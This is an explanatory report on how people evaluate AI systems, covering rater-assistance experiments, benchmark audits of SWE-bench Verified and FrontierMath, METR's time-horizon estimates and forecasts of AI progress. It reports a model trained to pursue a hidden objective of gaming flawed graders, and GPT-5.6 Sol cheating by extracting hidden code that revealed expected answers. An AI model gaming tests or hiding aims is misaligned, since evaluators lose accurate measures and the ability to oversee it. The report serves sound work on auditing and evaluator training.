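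The second study paid its later participants a $15 bonus for most questions they answered correctly, on top of $17.50 for each question they completed. Among people without the research list, accuracy was 74% both before and after the bonus was introduced. People with the list did slightly worse than the others before the bonus (72% compared with 74%), but not after it.

The bonus may have encouraged people to ignore poor suggestions, but the researchers also changed the instructions at the same time and told participants they could research for longer. The later group was smaller (39 people, compared with 67), and the researchers did not assign the bonus at random, so its effect is unclear. Money can't supply missing knowledge of surgery or Lojban, but it might matter more for a rater who knows enough to find a mistake and is short of time or patience.

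### Assistance that hides the model's mistakes

Besides the tool that split questions into subtasks, Shi and colleagues tested one that showed raters three possible answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short reason. The answers appeared in random order and without the model's confidence levels, so that raters would not simply pick the answer with the highest confidence.

Groups of three raters were right 62.5% of the time unaided and 61.7% with the three answers. The answers raised accuracy by 7.3 points on questions that Sonnet got right, but lowered it from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions that Sonnet got wrong. Sonnet was wrong on about 35 of every 100 questions, so unaided groups corrected about 13 of those mistakes and groups with the answers corrected about 7.

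Seeing alternatives seldom helped raters notice when the model's first choice was wrong, although Shi and colleagues had hoped it would. In a set of questions about deceptive AI, raters who chose from the list picked the correct answer only 11% of the time when it was one of the model's lower-ranked answers. Raters couldn't see the ranking, but the model may have given more persuasive reasons for its preferred answer.

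The subtask tool was supposed to leave the uncertain parts of a question to raters, but it often left them none. In one set of questions about different cultures, it filled in 96% of the subtasks in advance. Raters mostly reviewed the model's work instead of doing their own.

The loss matters most where a missed error is dangerous. In a test of AI agents, groups correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with the three answers, and 84.9% with the subtask tool. Both tools improved accuracy on safe plans, so raters seem to have become more willing to approve plans.

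These comparisons, like the earlier one, are observational. Shi and colleagues also paired each tool with a different model, so the results can't show which tool is better. Neither assistant could search the web, which probably contributed to a 26.3-point fall on one set of factual questions when raters saw the three answers.

The raters' own knowledge was still valuable. Someone who could always pick the right one when Sonnet and the unaided group disagreed would reach 78.0% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. Shi and colleagues tried many automatic rules for choosing between them, based on signals such as stated confidence, but on average these rules did no better than always using the more accurate of the two.

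They suggest asking raters for their verdict before showing them the model's. They also cite work by Jain and colleagues, in which people relied on AI more sensibly when they saw search results and evidence without the AI's verdict. Both ideas change the procedure and could be combined with training. Having evaluators commit to an answer first also creates a record of their unaided judgement, which a trainer can score.

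### Practice material with known answers

To score practice, trainers need cases whose answers are certain, and these experiments contain several kinds. In the Czech trial, the researchers knew which passage GPT-4o had written because they had generated it themselves. They have published their software, and a trainer could adapt it to show other material, such as two transcripts, one of which contains a fault.

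Errors can be planted in almost any output, as they were in the ChatGPT advice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which medical students attend a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, then make diagnoses with a built-in chatbot. A trainer could plant errors in the chatbot's answers and reveal them after each diagnosis. Students would then find out whether they can apply what the lecture taught them.

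The trainer has to decide how many errors to plant. Suppose a trainee learns to flag 80% of faulty outputs and 20% of sound ones. If half of the practice outputs are faulty, 80% of her flags will be right, and she may feel she has mastered the task. But if only 5% of the outputs at work are faulty, about 17% of her flags will be right. She needs some practice at a realistic error rate, even though she will take longer to encounter the same number of faults.

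Trainers can get natural errors instead by asking a model questions with established answers and keeping its mistakes, as Recchia and colleagues did with questions that experts had checked. Suitable questions are scarce, however. Shi and colleagues reviewed more than 40 sets of questions and kept eight, partly because many had unreliable answers or were too easy for the models. They required at least 90% of the answers in a set to be correct, so feedback based on a set that only just met this requirement could mislead a trainee on one case in ten.

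In an auditing exercise, people judge a whole model instead of a single output. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, trained a model to pursue a hidden aim. It tried to get high scores from the systems that grade answers during training, including where it had learned that their grading was flawed. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the aim, and three found it. The team that failed could only exchange messages with the model, while the others could also examine its internal workings and training data.

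Of these exercises, this one comes closest to an overall safety assessment, because the investigators must decide what to look for and when they have enough evidence. But the experiment compared teams with different access, not trained people with untrained ones. The winning teams may have succeeded because of what they could inspect, so the result offers little evidence about how to improve the judgement of someone who has only transcripts.

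Such exercises are also hard to repeat. A trainer can measure one person's error rate with a thousand short outputs, but an exercise about a hidden aim has only one answer to find, and a trainee who has heard the answer can't attempt that exercise again. To repeat the training, the trainer would need many models with different flaws, along with some sound ones to measure false alarms.

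## Errors found in real AI evaluations

Course designers need to know which mistakes evaluators make in practice. The best evidence comes from the few evaluations that organisations have publicly corrected or questioned. Each may have gone wrong because people lacked technical knowledge, the test was faulty, the result depended on an unsettled scoring rule, or people's judgement was biased.

### Coding tests that rejected correct answers

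SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI developers have widely used to report progress. Each comes from a real bug report or request in one of 12 open-source projects. The model reads the description, changes the code, and succeeds if the new code passes tests it can't see.

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Models may have been stuck on the hardest problems, or the problems may have been flawed. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported.

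They found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have. For example, one test looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description, so a working solution that used another name failed. In 26, the tests checked for work that wasn't in the description. For example, one description covered a single fault, but its tests covered three.

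The auditors chose problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% flaw rate doesn't apply to the other 362 problems. But the 82 flawed problems alone make up 16% of the full set. If no model could solve them fairly, a model that solved every other problem would score about 84%, barely above the best score at the time.

Leaked answers, by contrast, raised scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning identified roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had another model question systems from three companies about every problem, for up to 15 turns each. All three systems could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. OpenAI concluded that higher scores no longer showed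 better programming, and stopped reporting the scores.

Lack of knowledge probably does not explain the faulty tests. In 2024, three expert engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove this kind of fault, but missed these. The later reviewers worked in a larger group and had a useful clue, because a strong model kept failing the problems they were checking.

### Errors in a mathematics benchmark

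FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of very hard mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the flags, Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in all, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

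Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical. Every model scored higher on the corrected set, but the rankings were similar. Someone using the old scores would usually have picked the better of two models, but would have underestimated how good AI was at mathematics.

Such faults matter more as models improve. Suppose that a third of the problems, spread evenly, have a wrong answer on record. A model that can solve 6% of the problems would score 4%, and one that can solve 90% would score 60%. The two-point gap in the first case is easy to overlook. Experts wrote the problems, so the likely cause is again a faulty test rather than ignorance of the subject. Checking is also expensive when a typical problem takes a specialist several hours.

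Another disagreement over FrontierMath had less to do with the problems. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* compares two scores for OpenAI's o3-mini, both with the model set to reason at length. OpenAI reported over 32% when it told the model to use a programming tool, and Epoch reported 11% with its own software. The author suspects the gap came from differences in elicitation, meaning how the model was prompted and run. If that is right, someone who saw only the lower score would have badly underestimated the model because they lacked technical knowledge about how to run it. But nobody changed one condition at a time, so the two scores don't show how much the prompts and tools contributed.

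### Three estimates for one model

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's "time horizon", meaning how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with such runs:

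| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

A run in which the model cheats doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly. METR's usual rule counts the run as a failure, which may understate the model's ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for finding a loophole, which is a different skill. Discarding such runs left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

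The main cause was therefore an unsettled scoring rule. METR had a rule in advance, but the rule had never mattered so much. METR published all three figures and called none of them robust. It suspects that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat. A tester could therefore close the loopholes, state the rules more clearly and run the long tasks again.

METR still had to reach a verdict, so it relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. This approach resembles the political forecasters' use of comparison classes. It would work worst for a model that broke the trend, which is the kind of model an assessor most needs to notice.

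### Developers who misjudged their own speed

People can misjudge how AI affects their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

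The developers' estimate hardly changed, which could reflect confirmation bias or how little evidence they had to learn from. Each did about 15 tasks, roughly half of them with AI, and never did the same task both ways. Without careful records, nobody could reliably notice a 19% difference between two small groups of unlike tasks. A developer who learned almost nothing from the experience would have kept her earlier belief and given the same answers as a biased one.

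Outside experts, who had not done any of the tasks, made a larger error. Economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%. These forecasts were in line with two earlier experiments that Becker and colleagues cite, which found speed-ups of 21% and 56% on artificial coding tasks. But those experiments were a poor comparison class, because their tasks were simpler and needed little knowledge of an existing project.

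In a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer AI tools, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for developers from the first trial (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for new recruits (15% less to 9% more). The problem this time was that between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Others refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

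The trial therefore missed much of the work that AI was likely to help with most. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. It found the problem by asking participants how they chose their tasks; the recorded times alone would not have revealed it. The first trial is still good evidence that people can misjudge a tool's effect, but it is not good evidence that developers who now say AI makes them faster are wrong.

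In a later METR survey (2026) of 349 technical workers, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work. They knew about the earlier misjudgement, which may have helped them correct for the bias. METR weakly favours this explanation, but adds that its staff may have overcorrected or may do different work. Nobody measured the true increase, so the lowest estimates may not be the most accurate.

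### Forecasts of AI progress

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions whose answers are now known. On four measures of AI progress, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, a result to which experts had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%.

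The same forecasters expected too much of climate technology, so their errors on AI may not reflect a general bias against expecting rapid change. Superforecasters' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Training them to expect faster progress in every field would have made that forecast worse. The four AI results are also closer to one mistake than to four, because they all depended on the same rapid advance in language models.

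Experts did better than superforecasters on the AI questions, which suggests that knowledge of the field helped. But over all the questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than simple rules such as continuing the current trend. Accuracy on these questions was also almost uncorrelated with people's views on long-term risks, so it gives little indication of whose judgement on those risks to trust.

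The Forecasting Research Institute later found a similar underestimate, reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The median expert, asked in late 2025, predicted that the best score in 2026 on a set of hard programming problems would be 14%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 soon scored 33%, the level that the expert had predicted for the end of 2030. A reader noted in a comment under the post that 33% meant 5 problems out of 15. With so few problems, the top score among many models is probably due partly to luck, and forecasters should allow for that.

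Another forecast looks low, though it doesn't resolve until the end of 2026. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that METR's stricter time horizon, the length of tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by December. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed, when METR added one new model.

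### What evaluators changed in response

Some organisations now check results more systematically. The AI Security Institute published a protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025, and in October it published its reasons for reading agents' transcripts. A tester who writes down in advance which prompts and tools to try, and when to stop, is less likely to give up early on a model she expects to fail.

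The best published evidence that such checks change conclusions comes from METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. If METR had not looked for cheating, it would have estimated over 270 hours instead of 11.3. The audits of SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath also changed what people could conclude from the scores. The evidence on elicitation protocols is weaker, since the gap between 11% and 32% shows only that something about how people run a test can matter a great deal.

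Close reading can also help explain a result without changing the conclusion. Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings by hand, and used them with other data to examine 21 possible reasons for the slowdown. They found evidence for five reasons and against six, and couldn't settle the other ten.

It is hard to tell from a transcript what would have happened without the AI. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), an AI judge read 5,305 transcripts from seven staff members and estimated how long each task would have taken without AI. The results implied that AI had made people between 1.5 and 13 times as fast on those tasks, but the author believes the true productivity gain was substantially lower.

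### Which training the record favours

| Case | Most likely cause | Most relevant teaching |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Faulty tests and leaked answers | Test construction |
| Errors in FrontierMath | Faulty problems or answers | Test construction |
| Two scores for o3-mini | Different elicitation | Knowledge of AI systems |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Unsettled scoring rule | Test construction |
| Developers' view of their own speed | Bias, or too little evidence | Bias or statistics |
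| Second developer trial | Missing people and tasks | Test construction |
| Forecasts of AI progress | Unclear | Statistics and knowledge of AI systems |

Counted this way, the recorded errors support teaching people about test construction. Such a course would cover correct answers that a test might reject, requirements that the instructions leave out, leaked solutions, scoring rules for cheating, and data that are missing for a reason. Only the developers' estimates point at all clearly to biased judgement, and a measurement corrected even those.

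The count includes only errors that somebody discovered and published. A faulty test can be rerun years later, but if an evaluator gives too little weight to a worrying transcript, there may be no record of the mistake. Biases could therefore be common and still rarely appear in the count.

People also assign causes after they know that something went wrong, just as the physicians who reviewed diagnoses saw more bias in the ones that had failed. Several causes can operate together. The faults in SWE-bench Verified may have lasted so long because everyone expected low scores on hard problems and had little reason to question them. If so, confirmation bias contributed as well as the faulty test. There is also no comparison group of sound evaluations to show whether the people who made them knew more about tests or were less biased.

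The engineers who vetted SWE-bench Verified in 2024 were experts looking for faulty tests, and they still missed many. That is a reason not to expect too much from either course. More reviewers and a record of failed attempts may have helped them more than another lesson.

Researchers could use OpenAI's audit to test this directly. Its reviewers confirmed flaws in 82 problems but not in another 56. Researchers could randomly assign engineers to a lesson on test construction, a lesson on bias or an unrelated lesson of the same length, then ask them to judge a mix of these problems. Half of each group could also see solutions that had failed the tests. The results would show whether either lesson helped engineers find flaws, how many false alarms it caused, and whether seeing the failed solutions helped more.
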